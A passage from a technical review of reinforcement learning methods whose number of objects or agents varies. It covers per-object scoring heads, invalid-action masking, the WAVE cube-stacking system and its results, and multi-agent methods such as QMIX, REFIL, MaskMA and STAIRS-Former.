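The set of actions changes with the number of objects only when actions refer to particular objects. Zhou and colleagues' cube-pushing policies output four numbers describing the gripper's displacement, whether there was one cube or six. By contrast, strategy games, planning problems and robots that choose among ready-made skills usually have one action per object.

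### A score for every object

A scoring head replaces the separate rows of weights with a single function that scores every object. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder returns a vector hᵢ for each object and a pooled vector c that summarises the scene.
2. A small shared network f computes one score per object, zᵢ = f(hᵢ, c).
3. A mask sets the score of every unavailable object to minus infinity.
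4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The policy samples from them during training and usually takes the highest-scoring object in a test.

Suppose f has learned to score each cube as 3 minus one point for every 10 cm between the gripper and the cube. Cube 2 is already on its goal, so the mask removes it. The table shows the choice when only cubes 1 to 3 are present, and then when all five are.

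| Cube | Distance | Score | Probability with three cubes | Probability with five cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 2 (delivered) | 20 cm | masked | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 cm | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 15 cm | 1.5 | – | 0.34 |
| 5 | 40 cm | −1.0 | – | 0.03 |

Scoring the two extra cubes requires no new weights, but it lowers the probability of choosing cube 1, just as extra objects reduce the weight on each original object in an attention layer. Attention has to average over the objects, whereas a policy can choose the cube with the highest score at test time, which is still cube 1. This fails if f gives the wrong cube the highest score, which becomes more likely as the number of cubes grows.

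The scene summary c is a pooled vector, so its values can fall outside the range seen in training when the number of objects changes. If the resulting shift adds the same amount to every cube's score, the softmax cancels it, but if it changes some scores more than others, it can change the cubes' ranking.

In *MechRL* (2026), a study of how neural networks work internally, an agent cuts connections in a network to find the ones responsible for a behaviour. The number of candidate connections varies by behaviour. The policy scores every connection with shared weights, using the mean and maximum over all of them as a summary. When the agent cuts several connections at once, it picks them one at a time and rescores the rest after each pick, because two connections may matter only together.

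Some actions need more than one choice. "Put cube i on cube j" has 6 versions with three cubes and 90 with ten. Choosing each part separately keeps the number of scores small. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses a small strategy game in which an action names a unit, a type of order, its details and a target. On a map of 24 × 24 cells, there are about 3 billion combinations, but choosing each part separately takes 1,188 scores.

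The shared function can also score actions it did not see in training, if it receives a description of each one. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy that scores each available tool from the current state and a summary of how the tool behaves, which can be learned from videos of its use.

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) train policies for planning problems such as the blocks world, where the rules are known and the list of actions changes with the set of blocks. Their policy computes the state that each available action would lead to and scores the transition to that state rather than the action itself. A graph network reads both states, so the number of blocks can vary. The learned policies generalised almost as well as those from exact combinatorial methods, and the remaining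 failures came mainly from known limits on what graph networks can represent. The method needs a model that predicts the next state. A general policy may also take more moves than necessary, because finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is computationally intractable.

### Masks

Huang and Ontañón worked out how a mask affects learning. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. When the policy takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Masking the third action raises the other probabilities to 0.33 each and changes the gradient to (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). They proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so masking does not bias training.

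The zero in the third place explains why padding the output layer is risky. If a designer reserves ten rows but trains with only nine cubes, masking the tenth row throughout, that row stays untrained, like the input weights of a slot that training never filled. Its score is therefore meaningless when a tenth cube is added and the row is unmasked. A scoring head avoids this problem because it has no separate row for each cube.

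*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* tests how much masks help by training agents to harvest resources on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 cells. An agent selects a unit by choosing its cell, and usually only two units could receive orders, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest. Agents with a mask on units and targets reached the full score of 40 on every map. Other agents had no mask and instead received a small penalty for each invalid order. With the best penalty, they also scored 40 on the smallest map, but on the larger maps they averaged no more than 1 point with any penalty. Each map had its own agents, so the experiment shows that masks make learning easier but not that they help a policy generalise.

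Removing the mask from trained agents lowered the score to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, so a policy trained with a mask also needs one after training. During training, the same mask must apply both when the policy chooses an action and when the policy is updated. On the largest map, agents that used the mask only for choosing actions needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that used it for both.

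Masking invalid actions is now standard practice, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), which analyses training without it. Without a mask, each time an agent tries an invalid action, the update lowers that action's score. Because the network shares features between states, the update can also lower the score in unvisited states where the action is valid. A scoring head also shares its weights between objects, so penalising the choice of one blocked cube could lower the scores of similar cubes that are free.

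### One object at a time

A scoring head can also choose which object a separate skill should handle. The skill is a policy trained on a single object. In the running example, the scoring head gives it one cube and that cube's goal, so the skill always reads 4 + 6 = 10 numbers, whether the table holds three cubes or thirty.

This is enough when moving one cube never blocks or disturbs another. Errors still compound as the number of cubes rises, but the selector can pick a missed cube again.

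The approach runs into trouble when cubes affect one another:

- **Blocked goals.** As in the row of cubes on places A to D, the selector must start with a cube whose goal is free. If two cubes stand on each other's goals, no order works, and one of them needs a temporary goal elsewhere.
- **Covered cubes.** A skill that trained on free-standing cubes may topple a stack when it pulls out the bottom one.
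- **Neighbours.** As noted earlier, a skill trained on one cube can knock delivered cubes off their goals.

*Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between* (Redlich, 2024) combines simple skills with a planner that searches through future actions in an exact simulator. One skill grabs a block, and another places the held block on a second one. The grabbing skill was trained on scenes with one block and reads only the positions of the gripper and the chosen block. With these two skills, the planner needed an average of 623 seconds to stack five blocks. Redlich then trained a policy on three-block problems to guide the search. The policy returns a map of where to act next instead of a block number, so it also runs with five blocks. With its guidance, the five-block search took 7.2 seconds. Every test succeeded with and without the policy.

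The planner also cleared blocks off a covered target using the same two kinds of skill, grabbing and placing, although the skills had never been trained for that. A selector without a planner would have to learn this from reward, and real robots rarely have an exact simulator to plan with.

### Adjusting a frozen skill

Mattes and colleagues tried to learn the missing behaviour without a planner. Their minimum-pooling system, WAVE, described earlier, trains one policy to pick cubes for a frozen single-cube skill and another, the warping policy, to modify the skill's observations and actions. The skill holds the cube at the goal and never learned to release it.

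The selection policy scores every cube that is not on its goal. Its formula is

score = β·tanh(f) − α·(d + ℓ/p) + θ

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube, ℓ is roughly the distance from the cube to its goal, and p is the estimated probability that an attempt succeeds. Success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the bracket is the expected travel. For a cube 20 cm from the gripper and 30 cm from its goal, with p = 0.9, the expected travel is 20 + 30/0.9 ≈ 53 cm. For a cube only 10 cm from the gripper and also 30 cm from its goal, but with a neighbour in the way and p = 0.3, it is 10 + 30/0.3 = 110 cm. The policy therefore picks the farther cube.

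A shared network computes p and f from the cube's position and its surroundings, and training adjusts p to match the outcomes of past attempts. The term f lets the policy learn other preferences, but β limits how much travel they can outweigh. The bonus θ goes to the cube the robot is already handling, so the policy doesn't switch back and forth. Blocked cubes are left unmasked but become less favorable to choose, and the policy has to learn a workable order from reward.

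The editing happens 20 times a second, in four steps:

1. The system builds a scene that contains only the robot, the selected cube and its goal.
2. The warping policy reads a local view of fixed size, which describes the other cubes through the minimum-pooled scores described earlier. It then chooses a multiplier m and an offset o for each quantity z that the skill reads or commands.
3. The skill receives mz + o in place of each input and computes a command.
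4. The system edits the command in the same way and sends it to the robot.

The warping policy outputs a multiplier m and an offset o for each of 55 editable quantities, so it always returns 110 numbers. Setting m = 1 and o = 0 leaves a quantity unchanged. Adding 20 cm to the height of the goal makes the skill carry its cube over a neighbouring stack. With m = 0, the offset replaces the skill's value, which is how the policy opens the gripper to release a cube. If the policy only shifts the goal and nothing else touches the gripper or the cube, the skill behaves exactly as it would in a single-cube episode with that goal, and its success rate stays the same. That success rate isn't guaranteed when the policy overrides one of the skill's commands.

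Training starts close to the unedited skill, with 80% of the probability on "no change" for every number. The reward depends only on which cubes are in place. Mattes and colleagues scaled it so that the balance between placing cubes and keeping them in place stayed the same for any number of cubes. One training run took 500 million simulated steps and less than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

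### Results on two robots

The main tests used 16 cm cubes and a simulated gantry, a gripper that hangs from an overhead frame. A second set used 4 cm cubes and a simulated Franka Panda arm fitted with either a gripper or a rod for pushing. The table gives whole-task success in percent, averaged over three training runs with 20 episodes each.

| Robot and task | Training counts | 5 cubes | 7 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
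|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantry, stacks of three | 1–7 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 95 | 48 |
| Gantry, stacks of six | 1–7 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 72 | 13 | 0 |
| Gantry, line | 1–6 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Gantry, square | 1–9 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 85 | 55 |
| Gantry, pyramid | 1–6 | 100 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 8 |
| Gantry, wall | 1–8 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 85 | 67 | 38 |
| Arm with gripper, stacks of three | 1–7 | 87 | 63 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
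| Arm with gripper, pyramid | 1–6 | 47 | 28 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Arm with gripper, wall | 1–8 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Arm with rod, line | 1–9 | 100 | 98 | 80 | 78 | 62 | – |
| Arm with rod, square | 1–9 | 100 | 92 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The gantry results are strong evidence of extrapolation, especially for the line and for stacks of three. However, each success rate in the table is uncertain because it comes from only 60 episodes. In a larger test of the same policies, with 192 episodes per count, the success rate for stacks of three with twenty cubes was 81%, compared with 95% in the table. The rate for the pyramid was 43%, compared with 35% in the table.

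The success criterion is also lenient, because an episode counts as a success as soon as every cube is in place, even if the last one is still in the gripper. When a script opened the gripper and checked the cubes two seconds later, the success rate for stacks of three fell from 81% to 73% with twenty cubes and from 45% to 38% with thirty.

With the gripper, the arm's success with stacks of three fell from 92% with three cubes to 63% with seven, all within its training range, so its poor results beyond seven are weak evidence about extrapolation. Mattes and colleagues think the arm's large body knocks over neighbouring cubes. The rod is a better test on the line task, where success fell from 95% with nine cubes, the largest training count, to 78% with fifteen. On the square task, the rod has no free side to push from at the inner places, and success was already down to 60% with nine cubes.

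A stacking policy also controlled a physical arm, which had to move three of five cubes to finish two towers. All five cubes reached their places in 8 of 10 runs, and in 5 of those 8 the robot also released the last cube and both towers stayed standing.

Stacked cubes remained difficult in another way. When the gantry had to turn a finished pyramid into a square, it knocked the pyramid down and collected the cubes from the floor. Mattes and colleagues trained it further with a rule that ended the episode if a cube fell. It then succeeded 92% of the time with three cubes, 42% with six and 10% with ten. They suspect the cause is the skill, which had learned to pick up only free-standing cubes.

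### Progress per attempt

An attempt lasts as long as the same cube stays selected. Let p now be the share of attempts that place their cube, and let λ be the average number of placed cubes that an attempt knocks off. Each attempt then adds ρ = p − λ placed cubes on average. If this rate holds throughout an episode, placing N cubes takes at most N/ρ attempts on average.

At thirty cubes, p is 0.76 and λ is 0.64. Their difference, computed before rounding, is about 0.11, so the bound is 30/0.11 ≈ 273 attempts. The time limit is 20 seconds per cube, or 600 seconds in total, and an attempt takes about 2.3 seconds, so the robot has time for about 261 attempts. The table repeats this calculation for stacks of three at other counts.

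| Cubes | Net progress per attempt | Attempts needed on average, at most | Attempts the time limit allows | Success in these episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 5 | 26 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.52 | 13 | 61 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 27 | 87 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 100 | 174 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.11 | 273 | 261 | 41% |

Success falls as the two numbers of attempts get closer. Most failures with thirty cubes were timeouts. On average, 26.8 of the 30 cubes were in place at the best point in an episode, but placed cubes left their goals 126 times per episode, compared with 7.5 times with ten cubes.

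More time helps less than the table suggests. Tripling the time limit allows about 780 attempts, but success at thirty cubes rose only from 48% to 67%. The measured progress is an average over whole episodes, and late attempts probably make less progress than early ones because there are more placed cubes to knock over. On the pyramid, net progress was slightly negative at twenty cubes (−0.01), and the 19% of episodes that succeeded depended on lucky runs of attempts.

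### Which parts of the system matter

Mattes and colleagues retrained the system with one part changed at a time. The table gives average success over object counts beyond the training range, up to thirty.

| Version | Stacks of three | Square | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82% | 87% | 47% |
| Always the nearest cube whose goal is free and supported | 85% | 97% | 19% |
| Random cube whose goal is free and supported | 0% | 0% | 0% |
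| Edits to the skill's inputs only | 81% | 76% | 7% |
| Edits to the skill's commands only | 22% | 14% | 15% |
| Mean instead of minimum | 55% | – | 47% |
| Attention instead of minimum | 64% | – | 66% |

A simple nearest-cube rule did as well as or better than the learned selector on stacks and the square. Unlike the learned selector, the rule uses a hand-written mask for goals that cannot be filled yet. The learned selector was clearly better on the pyramid, where each upper cube depends on those below it.

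Editing only the inputs was nearly enough for stacks, but the pyramid needed both kinds of edit. The best way to combine the neighbouring cubes also depended on the task. Attention did better than the minimum on the pyramid, with 43% success against 8% at thirty cubes, but worse on stacks. The minimum may hide one of the two cubes that a pyramid cube usually rests on, although nobody has tested this explanation. All three versions give the warping policy an input of fixed size, which may matter more than the choice between them.

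### Baselines and earlier results

Mattes and colleagues compared WAVE with ten other methods on the line and on stacks of three, using the same robot and training on the same numbers of cubes for the same number of steps. Nine of the ten failed at the numbers of cubes used in training. They completed at most 2% of episodes with six cubes and none with more. The nine included the frozen skill and the transformers discussed earlier, further training of the skill on many cubes, a policy trained from scratch on WAVE's local view, and a policy that gave the skill intermediate goals. The last succeeded in 53% of two-cube stacking episodes but in at most 10% with three or more, because giving the skill a new goal doesn't train it to release a cube.

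These nine results show that the methods did not learn the task within this budget, but not how they would extrapolate after successful training, as Mattes and colleagues acknowledge. The transformer also ran with the settings from its original paper, which used a different robot and task. The only baseline that tests extrapolation is the version of WAVE that fixes its input edits at the start of each episode. On the line, it completed 55% of episodes with ten cubes and 35% with twenty, while the full system completed 100% and 93%. This supports updating the edits during an episode, but it does not compare WAVE with a different kind of method.

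The paper's comparison with published work is weaker still, because the tasks, robots, simulators and definitions of success all differ. Mattes and colleagues surveyed methods that learn the robot's movements and give every object a goal. The best whole-task results they found were 75% for stacking six blocks and 36% for a mix of tasks with eight cubes. They conclude that WAVE on the gantry handles two to five times as many objects, but on the arm with a gripper WAVE only matched the 75% at six cubes.

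Systems outside those criteria have gone further. In their survey, a graph-based policy trained on five blocks in a symbolic blocks world without physics solved 78% of problems with twenty blocks and 54% with thirty. Another system used virtual grippers that move blocks without grasping them, and assembled 91% of held-out sixteen-block structures.

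## Teams whose size changes

In the examples so far, a single robot moves all the cubes. If several robots share the job, the size of the team can also change, for example when the owner buys another robot or one breaks down. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains such a team with a shared reward, which every agent receives after each step regardless of which agent earned it. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the problem as one in which each agent receives its own partial observation and chooses its own action, and the next state depends on all the actions together.

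Training usually takes place in a simulator, which holds information that no single agent will have later. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm uses the full state and every agent's observations during training. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own past observations and actions.

### Where team size enters the design

Agents of the same type often share a policy, each running a copy of one network. All the agents' experience then trains the same weights, and a new member can run another copy if the network fits the new team. It may not fit, because the design can depend on team size in five places. The table is based on four numbers per observed teammate, as many enemies as agents, and, for the critic, 20 observation entries and 5 action entries per agent.

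| Part of the design | Three agents | Five agents | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's view of its teammates | 8 inputs | 16 inputs | Yes |
| One-hot agent number | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | Yes |
| Actions aimed at particular enemies | 3 actions | 5 actions | Yes |
| Input of a centralised critic | 75 inputs | 125 inputs | No |
| First layer of a mixing network with 32 units | 96 weights | 160 weights | No |

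Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit. In its standard form, each observation is a flat vector with one segment per unit, as Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The actions are four moves, stopping, doing nothing, and one attack per enemy. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists maps with 7 actions against one enemy, 8 against two and 10 against four.

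*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds each agent's ID number to its observation so that agents with shared weights can behave differently. However, a number not seen in training activates untrained weights. The number is often unnecessary, because agents usually stand in different places and so receive different observations. When two agents receive the same input, they can still act differently if they sample actions at random instead of always taking the best one.

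### Centralised critics

From one agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing during training because its teammates are learning too. The same action in the same situation can earn a reward early in training and nothing later. A centralised critic, a value estimator that takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input, reduces this problem because changes in a teammate's behaviour show up in that input.

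The simplest critic is an MLP whose input concatenates every agent's observation and action. With 20 observation entries and 5 action entries per agent, three agents give 3 × 25 = 75 inputs and five give 125, so a critic trained on three agents has the wrong input size for a team of five.

A centralised critic limits transfer to a new team size only if training continues at that size. Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, overstate the problem when they write that a centralised critic prevents a policy from generalising to other team sizes. The agents never use the critic when they act, so a designer can delete it and copy the policy to a larger team if the policy's inputs and actions fit the new size.

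A critic can also be independent of team size. In *Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guresti and Ure, 2021), a shared network encodes each agent's observation, two graph layers pass information between agents, and the critic sums the results before estimating the value, so the same weights work for any number of agents.

### QMIX

QMIX is a method for splitting the team's value into one value per agent. Q-learning needs the value of the best joint action in the next state, and the number of joint actions multiplies with every added agent. Rashid and colleagues avoid searching through them in three steps:

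1. Each agent's network estimates a value Qᵢ for each of that agent's actions.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, Q_tot.
3. The weights of the mixing network are never negative, so raising any Qᵢ can never lower Q_tot.

Because of the third step, the team's best joint action is the one in which every agent picks its own best action. Six agents with five moves each compare 30 values in total instead of 15,625. This property also lets each agent act alone after training.

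An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up the agents' values. Rashid and colleagues show the limitation of this with a two-agent game in which the first agent chooses between two payoff tables. One always pays 7. The other pays 0 if both agents then choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. The second table can't be written as a sum f + g, with f depending only on the first agent's choice and g only on the second's: if f(A) + g(A) = 0 and both mixed pairs give 1, then f(B) + g(B) must be 2, not 8. VDN estimated the payoff of 8 at 6.51 and chose the table that always pays 7, while QMIX estimated it at 8.00 and received it.

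Because QMIX uses a monotonic mixture, it cannot represent the values exactly when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as when two robots must choose different doors. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that the factorisation may not be possible in all problems.

The mixing network computes

Q_tot = f(q·W₁ + b₁)·w₂ + b₂

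where q lists the agents' values, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ has one row per agent. Training does not learn W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ directly. Separate small networks, called hypernetworks, produce them from the full state, so the agents' values can count differently in different situations.

Iqbal and colleagues name three parts of this design that depend on the number of entities, and replace each with attention:

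- **The input of each agent's network.** Attention over a list of units replaces the flat observation. A mask hides the units that the agent cannot see.
- **The input of the hypernetworks.** They read the full state as a list of units too.
- **The number of weights the hypernetworks produce.** With 32 units in the mixing network, W₁ has 96 entries for three agents and 160 for five. Attention returns one output vector per query, so using each agent as a query gives one row of W₁ per agent. For the parts that do not grow with the team, the method averages these vectors.

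The agents' networks can use only one attention layer over the units. If agent 1 can see agent 2 but not agent 3, a second layer would give agent 1 information about agent 3 through agent 2's updated vector. The hypernetworks have no such restriction because they are used only during training.

Like the critic, the mixing network is not needed when a trained team changes size. It has to accept a new team size only if the team keeps learning after the change, or if training includes teams of different sizes.

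### Training on random groups

Iqbal and colleagues added a training exercise to this attention version of QMIX to make REFIL (randomised entity-wise factorisation for imagined learning). They reasoned that an agent can often ignore most of the scene. In football, an attacker who has passed the defence only has to beat the goalkeeper, in both five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches. If the network learns the value of that situation, it should be able to apply what it learned in any match where the situation occurs.

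For each episode, REFIL splits all units at random into two groups. Every agent computes its values three times, once from all the units it can see, once from those in its own group and once from those outside it. The mixing network turns the first set of values into the usual estimate for the team. It combines the other two sets, 2n values for n agents, into a second estimate of the same quantity. The training loss gives the two estimates equal weight. When the team plays, each agent uses everything it can see.

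Iqbal and colleagues used a small game to test whether the random splits were necessary. Eight agents, each in one of two colour groups, had to gather with their own group in one of six cells, and could safely ignore the other group. Splitting the agents by their true colours gave no significant improvement over plain attention, while random splits did better. They suggest that random splits let the network reuse what it learned about a pair of agents in many line-ups.

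They then ran three sets of StarCraft battles between identical teams of three to eight units, with the number and types of units varying between episodes. REFIL won more often than the same network without random groups, and more often than a version that replaced attention with mean pooling. Agents trained on the random groups alone learned nothing useful, so the ordinary loss was necessary. The results are learning curves over six training runs.

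Training and test battles used the same range of three to eight units, so these experiments show that one network can learn many team sizes at once, but not that it generalises to unseen sizes. The action output also had a fixed size. Each enemy received a tag, and the network had one attack action for each of the eight possible tags. A ninth enemy would have no tag, so no agent could attack it.

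### MaskMA

A later design, *MaskMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), removes that last limit. It uses a transformer that learned to imitate expert play from recorded games on 11 StarCraft maps, rather than learning from reward. The transformer then played on 60 other maps without further training.

The network takes in the states of all units over the last ten time steps. During training, MaskMA randomly hides some units from others, and the share it hides is also random, between 0 and 1. During play, the mask instead hides whatever is outside an agent's sight. Training with many different masks prepares the network to see few or many units.

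MaskMA scores two kinds of actions differently at its output. It scores an action such as moving north from the unit's own vector. It scores an action aimed at another unit with a small shared layer, which reads the acting unit's and the target's vectors together. Because this scoring head is shared across targets, a new enemy needs no new weights.

On the 60 unseen maps, MaskMA won 77.75% of battles and the comparison method, MADT, won 43.72%. MADT uses one long list of actions with a mask, in which the same position can mean different things on different maps. MaskMA's advantage held at every size:

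| Units on the map | Unseen maps | MADT | MaskMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 23 | 43.6% | 74.4% |
| 10 to 20 | 22 | 46.8% | 80.1% |
| More than 20 | 15 | 39.5% | 79.5% |

Win rates differed greatly between maps, which the average does not show. MaskMA won every battle of five marines against five, and MADT won almost all of them. On five of the 60 maps, MaskMA won less than 12% of its battles. It won 99% of battles on a training map with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, but only 7% on one of those five maps, which has one fewer stalker on each side. The network could accept seven units instead of eight, so the encoding does not explain the lower win rate.

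Liu and colleagues tested their two ideas separately, but only on the training maps. A plain transformer won 8.0% of battles. Adding only random masks raised this to 39.9%, adding only the new action scores raised it to 41.6%, and adding both raised it to 89.4%. Because the masks helped even on the training maps, part of their benefit may come from matching agents' limited sight during play. The test did not measure how much the masks help with unseen team sizes.

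Another test changed the team size during a battle. Seven marines always lost to nine. When an eighth marine joined a fifth of the way through, the team won 80% of battles, and when it joined four fifths of the way through, the team won 11%. The policy could use a new teammate immediately, but it had already trained on battles of eight against nine.

### StarCraft results from 2026

In *STAIRS-Former*, Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) used a similar method called token dropout, which removes random units from each agent's input during training but always keeps the agent's own entry. Their network also applies its attention layers repeatedly and keeps both a short-term and a long-term memory. They trained it on recorded battles of three marines against three, five against six and nine against ten. The table compares its win rates after training on expert games with those of HiSSD, an earlier transformer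 method.

| Marines against enemies | In training? | HiSSD | STAIRS-Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | Yes | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 against 6 | Yes | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| 9 against 10 | Yes | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 against 4 | No | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| 10 against 10 | No | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| 12 against 12 | No | 78.8% | 99.4% |
| 7 against 8 | No | 43.1% | 25.0% |
| 8 against 9 | No | 49.4% | 35.6% |
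| 10 against 11 | No | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| 10 against 12 | No | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| 13 against 15 | No | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The number of units predicts these results poorly, and being outnumbered matters more. STAIRS-Former won nearly all battles of twelve against twelve, a size beyond its training range, but only a quarter of battles of seven against eight, a size between two it trained on. A simple plan may be enough against an equal number of enemies, but an outnumbered team has to use its units precisely, and the precise plan may differ between five marines and seven.

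There is no reference team trained on ten against twelve or thirteen against fifteen, so some of those losses may be unavoidable. Eight against nine is clearly winnable, since MaskMA won 87% of those battles after training on that map. STAIRS-Former, whose training maps included two stalkers with three and with four zealots, won 84% of the battles with two stalkers and five zealots, while MaskMA won 7%. The similarity between training and test battles seems to matter at least as much as the network.

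Jeon and colleagues report that STAIRS-Former won 77.9% of battles on training maps and 64.0% on unseen ones, against 64.8% and 54.7% for HiSSD, averaged over three sets of maps and four qualities of recorded play. Removing token dropout, which hides random units, lowered the average on unseen maps only to 61.8%, so dropout helped a little but was not the main source of the gain. On SMACv2, a harder version with random unit types and starting positions, STAIRS-Former averaged 31.0% on training maps and 30.0% on unseen ones. That small gap does not show strong generalisation, because the team had learned little on the training maps either.

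The same pattern appears in *DLM* (2026), which describes a language model trained to choose actions for teams. The model won more often on unseen maps that resembled its training data and less often on the hardest SMACv2 battles.

### One network, three tasks

The clearest evidence that the task affects transfer comes from an older experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues applied one design to three tasks. Simulated robots moved around a square with sides of 2 units:

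- **Coverage.** Each robot has to reach a different landmark, and there are as many landmarks as robots.
- **Formation.** The robots have to form a regular polygon around a single landmark, with one robot at each corner.
- **Line.** The robots have to spread out evenly in a line between two landmarks.

All robots shared one policy and had no ID numbers. Each robot used attention to reduce the landmarks to one vector, then exchanged messages with its teammates in three rounds, also by attention. In one version every robot could communicate with every other, and in another only with those within 1 unit. Agarwal and colleagues trained a team of five robots for each task and tested its policy on teams of two to eight. The table gives success rates in percent.

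| Task and communication | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (trained) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, unrestricted | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Coverage, within 1 unit | 84 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 74 |
| Formation, unrestricted | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Formation, within 1 unit | 1 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| Line, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |
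| Line, within 1 unit | 0 | 16 | 76 | 99 | 45 | 16 | 8 |

With unrestricted communication, the success rate on the coverage task fell from 98% with five robots to 41% with eight, and on the formation task it fell from 100% to 1%. Compounding individual errors explain little of either drop. If each robot in the coverage task had stayed as reliable as the 98% rate for five robots implies, a team of eight would have succeeded 97% of the time.

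The tasks differ in whether the right behaviour depends on team size. In coverage, "go to a landmark that nobody else is taking" is correct for any number of robots. In formation, neighbouring robots have to stand 72 degrees apart around the landmark in a team of five, 60 degrees apart in a team of six and 45 in a team of eight. A robot whose neighbours are 60 degrees away on each side should therefore stay put in a team of six but move in a team of five. In the line task, if the outer robots stand on the landmarks, the gap between neighbours shrinks from a quarter of the line with five robots to a seventh with eight. With two robots, the line task only requires them to go to the ends, but the trained policy never succeeded.

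The network can solve formation with larger teams. Six robots trained from scratch reached 100% in both versions, and a team that had grown to ten during training also reached 100%. The failure comes from applying a rule learned with five robots to a team of eight.

Restricting communication improved results on the coverage task at larger team sizes, from 41% to 74% with eight robots. Agarwal and colleagues do not explain why, but the number of messages may be the reason. With unrestricted communication, a robot receives messages from four teammates in a team of five and from seven in a team of eight, which is more than it ever did in training. With communication restricted to 1 unit, the averages are 1.9 and 3.4, because two robots at random positions in this square are that close about 48% of the time. Both averages lie within the training range of zero to four. The restriction gave no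 such benefit on the formation task, where the rule itself changes.

A policy transferred from a smaller team can also outperform one trained directly at the new size. On a coverage task, six robots with restricted communication succeeded in 5% of episodes when trained from scratch, but in 99% when they used a policy copied from a team of five. A low score for a team trained at its own size therefore doesn't always mean that the task is impossible.

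### Training size against test size

Guresti and Ure trained separate teams of several sizes and tested each at every size. Their agents shared an MLP that took a local observation as input. In one task, cars had to cross a road junction without colliding. The table gives the share of successful tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Cars in training | 3 cars in test | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
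| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Policies trained with many cars also worked with few, but the reverse was not true. Three cars form 3 pairs that could collide and twenty form 190, so a car seldom has to give way when it trains in a group of three.

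The second task showed the opposite pattern. Predators hunted prey on a 20 × 20 grid and lost half a point whenever one of them attempted a capture alone. In a team of 80, policies trained with 2 predators scored 797 and those trained with 80 scored 790. In a team of 5, policies trained with 5 predators scored 42 and those trained with 80 scored 11.

Guresti and Ure conclude that training with fewer agents can be an efficient way to prepare policies for large teams, but their results support this only for tasks that get easier with more agents. With 80 predators on 400 cells, a partner is usually nearby, and all the policies scored close to 10 points per predator, so their scores differed little. Five predators on the same grid have to find one another first, which agents trained in a crowd had little need to learn.

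### Copying one agent's policy

Some teams train without a shared network. In the copying experiment described earlier, Takahagi and colleagues trained each of the four original agents independently, so there was no centralised critic or mixing network to resize. Copies of one policy can still act differently, because each agent reads its own region instruction and a map that combines the other agents' instructions.

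The table compares copied teams with teams trained at their own size.

| Team size | Reward, trained at this size | Reward, copied | Change in reward | Change in objects collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% | −0.2% |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% | −6.7% |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% | −2.8% |

The team of four lost performance only because of copying one agent, since the team's size did not change. Maps of where each agent collected objects suggest why. Separately trained agents had divided their assigned region among themselves, while copies of one agent spread evenly over it.

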